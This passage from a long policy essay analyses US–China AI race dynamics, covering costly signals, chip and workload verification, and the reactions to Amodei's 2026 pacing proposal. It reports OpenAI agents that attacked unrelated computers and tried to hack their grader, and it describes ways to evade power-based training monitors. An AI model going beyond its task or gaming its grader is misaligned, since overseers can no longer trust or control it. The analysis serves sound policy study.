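In a second experiment, the same team avoided that problem by trying to change people's beliefs before they played. They randomly assigned 127 American adults to watch one of two real CNN interviews, which presented economic relations with China as either beneficial or harmful to the United States. Those who saw the negative interview expected 59 per cent of Chinese players to attack, while those who saw the positive one expected 51 per cent to. The negative group also attacked Chinese players 13 percentage points more often than Japanese players, compared with 3 points in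 the positive group, though the difference between these gaps fell just short of statistical significance. Anger about China's rise seemed to explain more of the effect than distrust did, so alarming talk about a rival may make people more likely to attack partly by making them angry.

In the student experiment, the researchers offered people who had pressed the button a milder attack instead, which cost both players the same small amount and ruined neither. Most accepted. Even in the tense pairing of Chinese students with Japanese players, only 15 per cent of the Chinese students insisted on the harsher attack. Most of the attackers apparently wanted to be safe and did not mind if the other player was safe too. A government that fears a rival's AI has no equivalent option, though reliable verification would come close.

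The results were less reassuring in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, where 57 per cent of players attacked when both could, but so did 32 per cent of those whose partner could not attack them. Fear of being attacked cannot explain the second figure, which is far higher than the 1 in 26 in the original study. When players could also choose the milder attack, fewer than 20 per cent chose the harsh one in either situation.

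Being stronger than a rival does not necessarily make people less likely to attack either. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found that attacks were most common when a group of three faced one person. They had expected the most attacks when players faced a group. The result fits Pomeroy's finding that people who feel their country is powerful see other countries as more threatening, though three students in a laboratory are very different from a superpower.

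These experiments show that fear alone can lead some people to attack a partner who would have left them in peace, but they don't show how often leaders would do so. The players had about 30 seconds, could not talk and faced no retaliation. An American president considering an attack on a Chinese data centre would have time to take advice and would have to think about nuclear war. The closest real parallel may be secret sabotage whose planners believe the victim will never learn who did it.

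### Role-playing the race

Role-play exercises add some elements that laboratory experiments leave out, including negotiation and players who know the subject. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition between governments and AI companies. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

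The players chose the embargo, but the moderator decided its consequences. The session is therefore some evidence of what informed people do when they play a government in a race, but almost no evidence of how Beijing would respond to an embargo.

Facilitators looking back on 43 sessions of the game, held over four years, recalled that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that good outcomes usually depended on international cooperation. Teams often negotiated agreements, but these were hard to sustain. The facilitators also stressed cybersecurity, since a team can gain a lead by stealing from a rival as well as through its own development. These impressions come from people who helped to run the game, so they partly reflect the assumptions built into it.

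Another exercise shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the beliefs organisers write into the roles. One participant described two sessions. In the first, the American government was competent and very worried about AI, so it led an international pause and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was competent and very worried, and it also refused to accept American dominance. The other players behaved as the group expected their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily. The participant noted that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two sessions prove little, but they raise the possibility that it may matter which government fears the technology, which most formal models leave out.

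The think tank RAND has run exercises on a larger scale. Girven, who works on them, reports 52 two-hour sessions with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per session. Each session used one of nine crises, such as economic disruption, cyberattacks or AI agents that escape control. Girven describes the purpose of the exercises as preparation rather than prediction. Players respond to a crisis that has already begun, so the exercises are of limited use for predicting whether a government would race in the first place.

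Exercises in which real officials play themselves have more realistic participants than experiments with students, but those participants may still act differently than they would at work. They may be bolder because a bad decision in a game can't lose them an election or a company. They may also race because the organisers have told them that the game is about a race. The exercises are therefore much more useful for revealing moves that planners had not considered than for estimating how likely those moves are.

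### What the public would support

Surveys reach far more people, but they measure opinions rather than decisions. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, 39 per cent supported developing AI weapons. Support rose to 53 per cent when respondents were told that another country was building them.

Overall support rose by 14 percentage points, enough to turn a minority into a majority, as one would expect if some Americans see AI weapons as a trust dilemma. But most people's answers did not depend on the rival, and nearly half of the respondents still did not support the weapons. The question also stated as fact what the rival was doing, which governments often cannot be sure of. AI weapons are a special case because an army can use them to defend against a rival's AI weapons. If a rival tried to build superintelligence, people who think that neither country could control it might not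 become more supportive of building an American one.

*Beyond Killer Robots (2026)* provides some comparable evidence from China. It reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. Respondents did not oppose military AI in general, and those who thought AI was beneficial were considerably more supportive.

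People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This conflicts with the formal models, in which fear of the technology favours restraint. Some respondents may have been thinking of the risk from other countries' AI, in which case fear of the technology and fear of a rival would both increase their support. The survey found a correlation and cannot show whether that is the reason. Chinese respondents may also have been careful about what they told a pollster on a military subject.

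Public opinion probably affects which policies a government can pursue more than which ones it wants. A president who wanted to build AI weapons could win over some doubters by pointing to a rival's programme, whether or not the programme was real. Restraint would be easier for a president who preferred it if voters could see that the rival was holding back.

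## Can a rival be convinced that one's intentions are peaceful?

Suppose an American president promised Xi Jinping that the United States would never use superintelligence to dominate China. A sincere president would make the same promise as one who hoped to dominate China later and wanted no interference until then. Xi would therefore learn very little from the promise, which game theorists would call cheap talk.

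Patell and Guest think diplomacy is still worth some effort. Officials who stress the same aims for years give at least weak evidence of what they want, and regular talks let each government find out whether the other believes it. But a government that fears for its survival will want a costly signal, an action that demands more sacrifice than a hostile rival would accept.

### Why peace is harder to signal than war

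*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that a country can prove it is willing to fight more easily than it can prove it is peaceful. A country that really will fight can stake its reputation on doing so without expecting to lose it, since it doesn't plan to back down. A country that wants to look peaceful usually has to make itself weaker, for instance by cutting its forces, which also leaves it more vulnerable to third countries. Many peaceful governments will therefore send only a weak signal, which a hostile government can copy without giving up much.

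A country that is growing stronger has more trouble convincing rivals that its intentions are peaceful, because even a hostile country has good reason to behave well until it is stronger. In the early 2000s China cooperated with American-led institutions, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same to protect its growth. Now the United States may be about to grow much stronger through AI. China can still retaliate today, so Beijing can infer little from current American good behaviour about how the United States would act with superintelligence.

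A peaceful country can also look hostile. In the late nineteenth century, Britain found it hard to tell whether the protectionist United States opposed free trade or was just leaving Britain to maintain it. Rivals may find it just as hard to judge the intentions of a government that contributes little to shared AI safety research.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions. The table adds an AI example of each type, drawn from CSET and from Patell and Guest.

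| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on its conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty when using AI |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large centres for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Running a system that accounts for how data centres use their chips |
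| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Placing AI chips in a country that could seize them |

Patell and Guest ask which of these signals would work for a country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Sunk and instalment costs would fail. Suppose a war would leave each side 30 worse off, and a hostile government would gain 50 from dominating its rival. A peaceful government would accept a loss of up to 30 to send a signal that prevented the war. A hostile one would accept a loss of up to 80, because preventing the war would also let it gain the 50 later. Any loss large enough to deter the hostile government from sending the signal would also deter the peaceful one. New testing centres may make AI safer, but a government planning to dominate its rivals could be willing to build them too.

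Tying hands avoids this problem because a government is penalized only if it breaks its word. In the example, a penalty of more than 50 would make even a hostile government keep its promise. The rival usually couldn't tell from the promise whether the government was hostile, since a hostile government would make it too, but the rival would be safe either way. A hostile government would refuse to promise, and so reveal its hostility, only if it feared leaving its advantage unused more than it feared a war.

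A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, while Patell and Guest cite a more encouraging survey experiment from 2025. Allies might punish the United States by leaving, but an ally that depends on American protection could hardly do so.

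Reducible costs put property at stake instead of reputation. In Quek's example, a country pays up front for bomb shelters and recovers part of the cost through lower losses if it goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that the country sending the signal recovers its costs by keeping the peace. For example, the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

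In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when the cost was low. This is encouraging for the idea of holding chips abroad, but Quek writes mostly about threats, so the result may not apply to promises of restraint.

A country strong enough to dominate its rival might also be strong enough to take the chips back. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the attacker would have to strike two countries at once. Washington would also worry that the host might seize the chips over an unrelated dispute.

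### Growing power and changing leaders

Even a large penalty may seem small to a country with a decisive advantage, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If AI made the American economy many times larger, chips that are valuable today could be worth little to it, and a country that could impose its will on everyone would have little need for a good reputation. They suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or holding something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though these seem unlikely to restrain a government that would otherwise seize world power.

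A government may be sincere now but become hostile later, which has been called a type shift problem. Elections replace presidents, and a president who stays in office may want different things once domination becomes possible. OpenAI's other founders had a similar fear about Musk in 2017. Regular diplomacy, including contacts through the incident channel agreed in 2026, helps a little because it gives a rival new evidence of the government's intentions after each change.

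A rival that trusts the other side's present leaders may still have reason to attack. Suppose it rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a preventive war, which would remove that danger, at 30. It does better by attacking if it puts the chance of being dominated above 30 per cent. If it expects four more presidents to hold the advantage, and thinks each has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one will be hostile is 34 per cent.

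This assumes that the leading country will certainly gain a decisive advantage. If the rival thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance of that, it attacks only when it thinks hostile intent is more than 60 per cent likely, because half of 60 is 30. In general, it attacks if

*a* × *h* > *c* / *V*

where *a* is the chance that the leading country gains a decisive advantage, *h* is the chance that it would use the advantage to dominate, *c* is the cost of a preventive war to the rival and *V* is the cost of being dominated.

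Uncertainty about whether a rival will gain a decisive advantage therefore makes reassurance much easier. Suppose Beijing thinks American intentions are 70 per cent likely to be hostile. If Beijing were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, Washington would have to bring that estimate down to 30 per cent to prevent an attack. If Beijing thought the chance of such an advantage was only 50 per cent, lowering the estimate to 60 per cent would be enough, and several modest measures together might achieve that. If Beijing put the chance at 20 per cent, it would not attack even if it were certain of American hostility.

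A rival is also easier to reassure if it doubts that its own attack would work. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the leading country, attacking would make sense only if the rival thought the chance of being dominated was above 60 per cent, rather than 30 per cent.

Doubts about whether AI would give a decisive advantage may not last. If AI progress raised the estimated chance from 50 to 90 per cent, the rival would attack once it thought hostile intent more than 33 per cent likely. Measures that reassure a rival today could then be too weak, so governments that want to do this have a reason to start early.

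### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it impossible, or nearly impossible, for a country to dominate its rivals. No such guarantee exists yet, but governments could adopt some weaker measures now.

Developers already write documents on how their models should behave, and they could add a rule against helping to violate another country's sovereignty. This would be a real signal of peaceful intentions, particularly if a law made the rule hard to remove, but not a guarantee, because a model's owner can retrain it and users often find ways around its rules.

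Congress could require a president to consult it before a first strike, though the wording would determine whether the requirement covered an attack carried out by AI. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI attack might meet neither condition.

Limits built into hardware would be harder to remove. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put a second processor in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip, to check what the chip was doing and enforce limits on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists this design among the mechanisms that still need research, and its designers say that strong physical security could take several years. Even with such limits, an AI without obviously dangerous abilities might help scientists invent something that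 the military could use to dominate a rival.

Active shields, weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, are even more speculative. Nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use, so there is some precedent for restricting a weapon. A missile that disabled itself in a rival's airspace would only have to detect its location. A weapon that had to detect whether its country was under attack would be much harder to build, because both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. A rival would also need proof that most of the arsenal had these limits and that nobody was building replacements without them.

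Another problem is that AI models help to build their successors, and a limit on one model protects nobody if the next model lacks it. Developers could try to make each model pass the limit on to the next, but people could not then easily change the models' aims. Being able to correct those aims is a basic safeguard against losing control of AI.

### What inspectors can check

Most of these measures would do little to reassure a rival that couldn't check them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must both confirm that owners have accurately declared how they use their AI chips and rule out undeclared uses.

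Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent verification methods: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. States will probably be able to evade the technical methods until research has advanced considerably.

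New chips are the easiest to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but they expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for.

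Those chips could fill hidden data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest part of enforcing an agreement. Satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because they need large and distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

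Inspectors could not rule out that a government was hiding a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. China plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips for its most ambitious AI projects, so a hidden site near the top of that range could matter a great deal. However, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be better able to detect hidden sites.

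At a known data centre, inspectors would want to know whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five seconds of readings to distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

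They then disguised the training in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had no earlier examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth, which mixed small updates to a model with ordinary use, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would be a drawback for cheaters even if they escaped detection.

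In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach, in which the monitor learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds. But a cheat could make it miss training by secretly training a model while inspectors made the initial recordings it learned from. Adding 18 short stretches of training to 340 of permitted work made the monitor miss all training disguised in one particular way. It still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem.

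Both studies used a single chip, and large data centres would bring new difficulties. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though inspectors could focus on alarms that appeared on many chips at once.

Inspectors cannot yet check some aspects of how a country develops and uses AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a direct ban on dangerous AI unworkable at present because people do not understand the dangers well enough. They would have inspectors look for large training runs instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident about how a country was using its AI.

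Better processors would fill some but not all of these gaps. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that a country with such processors in its data centres could prove how much computing power and data a training run used. Inspectors could then check that every published model came from a verified run. But a country could still escape this check by training its best model elsewhere and never publishing it.

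Katzke and Futerman were more hopeful in 2024. They argued that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, and inspections have worked in the past where such a difference existed. The new tests support this only in part. Training does look different from ordinary use, but a power sensor could not distinguish training a large commercial model from attempting superintelligence. No sensor could show what a government would do with the finished model. Inspection is therefore much better at supporting a promise not to build a system than a promise to use it peacefully.

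Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Leaders who expect superintelligence before then would have to rely mainly on visits, sensors added from outside and people willing to talk.

Inspections can dissuade a rival from attacking even if they sometimes miss a secret project. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leading country has a secret project that would end in domination. With the costs in the earlier example, the rival would attack because its estimate is above the 30 per cent threshold. But if inspectors would find such a project 80 per cent of the time, and they find nothing, the rival's estimate should fall to about 12 per cent, which is below the threshold.

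### Inspection and secrets

The United States and China both have secrets to protect, and the more inspectors can see, the more they may be able to steal. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A Chinese sensor in an American data centre might therefore help China copy the model it was there to check. A list of data centres would also be useful to anyone planning sabotage.

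Rivals could analyse measurements of a site on computers that both sides have vetted and guard together, so that each learns only whether the site has passed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

Cruder sensors may also help. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their software worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many measurements. A slow sensor might show that a chip was training without revealing much about the model, though someone would have to test how much the sensor leaked.

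Ansari argues that the equipment should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, which requires it to reveal tampering but not to make it impossible. A government that found a broken seal would have reason to worry, even if it could not tell what the other side had done.

### Does reassurance give too much away?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. This is their reply to hawkish officials who might object to any concession to an adversary. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a war. Patell and Guest ask the United States only to commit itself not to threaten China's survival. It could still keep its lead in AI and use that lead to grow richer.

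This reply is convincing for a pledge about sovereignty, because a peaceful United States would give up almost nothing by making one. It is weaker for chips held abroad or weapons that cannot fire first, because these could leave the country more exposed to a hostile rival. Patell and Guest also accept that a rival might use its fears to demand further promises, and they list this among the problems that still need research.

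Dan Hendrycks and a co-author reject the whole approach, claiming that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. But the threshold example suggests that peace requires less trust than Hendrycks and his co-author assume. A rival needs only enough trust to make war the worse choice, and it may not need much if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible.

A government facing a hostile rival would still have to deter it, but deterrence also depends on reassurance. Thomas Schelling, whom Yoder cites, observed that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save them. If Beijing expected the United States to dominate China regardless of what China did, it would have no reason to give in to American threats.

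## Do rivals believe a developer that calls for restraint?

On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

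He used "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to check it. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

In the first of the plan's three steps, each frontier developer would let outside experts work on its premises as "embedded evaluators". They would have desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to take this step whatever its competitors did.

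Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help because competition law might forbid some of these agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. They might start with a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons and with safety tests before release, and later agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. Amodei thought a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

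He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling and distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his hope that democracies would keep a lead "as large as possible". This part of the plan shaped much of the reaction.

### Support from competitors

Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

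The rivals who agreed with Amodei didn't have to trust him, because they had evidence of their own. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were OpenAI's, and Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at his company for weeks. Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body in July that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

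Musk had suggested that summer that companies review one another's models for a week or two before release, reasoning that competitors "have an incentive to keep the others honest" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). The idea is attractive because it makes use of the companies' distrust of one another, but a competitor would also have an incentive to exaggerate the faults it found.

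Musk may also have had a business reason to endorse Amodei's call. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. But if Anthropic slowed down, it might need less computing power, so it is not obvious that the endorsement served his business.

Altman welcomed federal rules but disagreed with Amodei on one practical point, saying that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before acting. This matters for judging sincerity because a company that says it cannot act without an exemption can blame the government if nothing happens.

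Other executives did not want a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg said every developer already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said market forces were enough. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators, but not control by "a handful of entities". If Meta stayed out of an agreement, its members would have to worry about a competitor at home as well as in China.

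### The president's reading

Trump replied on 14 September that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* quotes one post in which he mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel", and another in which he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, since the government already had enough power over the companies.

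His main evidence was America's lead. He wrote that the outburst over AI was happening only because the United States was so far ahead. That lead might explain why a foreign rival would want Americans to slow down, but it doesn't explain why the leading American companies would.

Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. On that view, the leaders would not expect the rules to bankrupt them.

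Republican allies made simpler arguments that didn't depend on Amodei's motives. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that the companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted developers to be accountable for what they built, but also wanted to stay ahead of China. If China would keep developing AI regardless, an American slowdown would be equally dangerous whether or not the call for it was sincere.

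Sacks, the former White House adviser, attacked Amodei's motives, but he also argued that if these companies thought superintelligence so dangerous, they could simply agree not to build it. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports his warning that it would look like blackmail if they held back only in exchange for the rules they preferred. The companies can reply that an agreement among competitors may be illegal, and that anyone who stops alone will fall behind. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training on its own that summer, so the companies could do at least part of what Sacks asked.

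### Chinese evidence of bad faith

The Chinese foreign ministry answered Amodei with a general warning against fearmongering and confrontation. State media went further, and cited facts about Anthropic's business.

Global Times began by noting that Amodei's essay came out a day after Anthropic's plans to sell shares became public. Reuters had reported that the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that investors might now see any slowdown in Anthropic's growth as "responsible leadership".

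The newspaper then reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $35 billion with the data-centre firm Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, and was paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic had not slowed its own work. OpenAI, which endorsed the slowdown, had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

Anthropic's own work was a fair test of its sincerity, and Anthropic failed that test in September. The contracts show that Anthropic expected to remain very large, but they are weaker evidence of insincerity. A company may need years of computing power to serve its customers even if it trains new models more slowly, and it can also use computing power for safety research.

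Global Times also quoted Sacks's attack on Amodei. The Chinese newspaper used an American official's suspicion of an American company as evidence that the company was deceiving the world, even though Sacks wanted the United States to win the race.

A few days later, experts told the same newspaper, Global Times, that calls to slow down and refusals to slow down were both ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The article cited a Stanford report as evidence of American anxiety. The report put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent.

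Chinese developers had nearly caught up, which gives their American competitors a motive to contain them. But if the analysts count both slowing down and speeding up as containment, nothing an American company does about its pace could change their minds. Ma's claim is easier to test, because he predicted that no company would actually slow down.

Trump thought the slowdown proposed in Amodei's essay would help China, while the Chinese analysts thought Amodei's plan would hold China back. Trump was reacting mainly to the half of the plan that would slow American companies, which would help China catch up. The analysts were reacting mainly to the other half, tighter chip controls, which would make catching up harder.

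### American critics and the share sale

Many American critics also noticed the share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's objection is about whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, so it would hold even if Amodei were sincere.

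Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Huang had said a week earlier that AI companies were stressing security because they planned to sell security products. Both men also had commercial interests, since Cohere competes with the companies that would write the standards and Nvidia sells more chips when companies race to develop AI.

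The essay's timing doesn't settle the matter because it fits several explanations. The essay came a day after the share sale was disclosed, days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and less than three weeks after the evaluator METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The share sale doesn't clearly favour one explanation either. Investors would welcome rules that keep out smaller competitors, but they might not welcome a chief executive's warning that the company's main product could cause a catastrophe. Altman told Fortune on the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because doing so would be "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety.

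Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders called the plan a start, but said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes", according to The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026). His objection did not depend on whether Amodei was sincere.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, liked the evaluators but objected to what Amodei's essay said about China. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Shultz replied that Amodei gave no evidence that Chinese developers were unconcerned, and that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. In May, Anthropic had offered some evidence of Chinese carelessness by comparing safety tests. But Amodei's essay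 relied on the claim that American companies were careful, at a time when that claim was unusually hard to defend.

### Slowing down while pulling ahead

Amodei wrote that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China, which is why he combines a slowdown with chip controls. If American companies delay while Chinese ones carry on, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. In May, Anthropic had put the lead at several months or more, which may well be less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted for safety work. Slowing China's progress would therefore give American companies more time to be careful.

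He also thinks that widening the lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

Beijing could see the same policy as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A lead built to allow for caution looks the same as one built for coercion until the leader uses it. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society on a question Beijing must also be asking: if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

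Amodei could have made the friendlier interpretation easier to believe by saying how large a lead would be enough and which controls the United States would relax once it had that lead. A lead "as large as possible" has no upper limit. Chinese officials could have held him to a more specific statement, although they would still have had to ask whether Washington agreed with him.

His timelines are also hard to reconcile. He feared that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, but expected the room for negotiation to grow over three to five years. The narrow agreements he wants first could come sooner, but a Chinese official might still wonder why someone who thought the danger was so close would put off the larger bargain.

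Each side wants the other to go first. In the syndicated report NDTV carried, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that if Washington wanted cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and other "containment measures", because dialogue on sensitive technology required mutual trust. Amodei wants to keep the controls until a wider lead makes a deal easier. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. China could end that threat by agreeing to a deal, so it would at least be clearer than the present chip controls, which set no such condition.

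The New Indian Express applies the race model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's plan, and concludes that China would stop racing if it became more afraid of losing control, not if it had fewer chips. It criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. This is a good criticism if the aim is to persuade China to slow down, but Amodei could answer that without chips, China is less likely to catch up even if it keeps trying.

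Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". That would give China a motive for a preventive attack even if it believed that Amodei wanted the lead to allow time for safety research.

### The September summit

Xi visited Washington two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. The two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with a meeting due by November.

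The name of the U.S.-China "super intelligence" dialogue makes it sound more ambitious than it is. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it means fake, and the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" instead. The name is therefore no evidence that either government was worried about machines far more capable than people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

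The agreement does not show that Beijing had come to believe Amodei, either. American and Chinese officials had been discussing AI talks since at least May, and Bessent had worked on the channel in meetings just before the summit. Governments that distrust each other have good reason to want such a channel, because it reduces the chance that one will mistake an accident for an attack.

Trump then rejected a slowdown again, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in the lead should not open up its work to others. By Amodei's reasoning, a lead of that size would let American companies spend up to a year on safety, but Trump treated the lead as something to protect.

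It is unclear whether the dialogue met on schedule. In November, The Straits Times still described the two governments as preparing for it. At the end of that month, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the hotline and encouraging further cooperation, but both of those came from the summit, not the dialogue. There will be little evidence of how far either government is willing to cooperate until they report an incident to each other or agree on a shared test.

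### Six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) did more than ask others to act. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Embedded evaluators had already begun work at Anthropic.

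In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit self-improving AI and pace frontier development. He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This complaint is relevant to the promise because Anthropic alone would decide whether AI could be built safely.

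Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The small effect is not surprising, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies were continuing.

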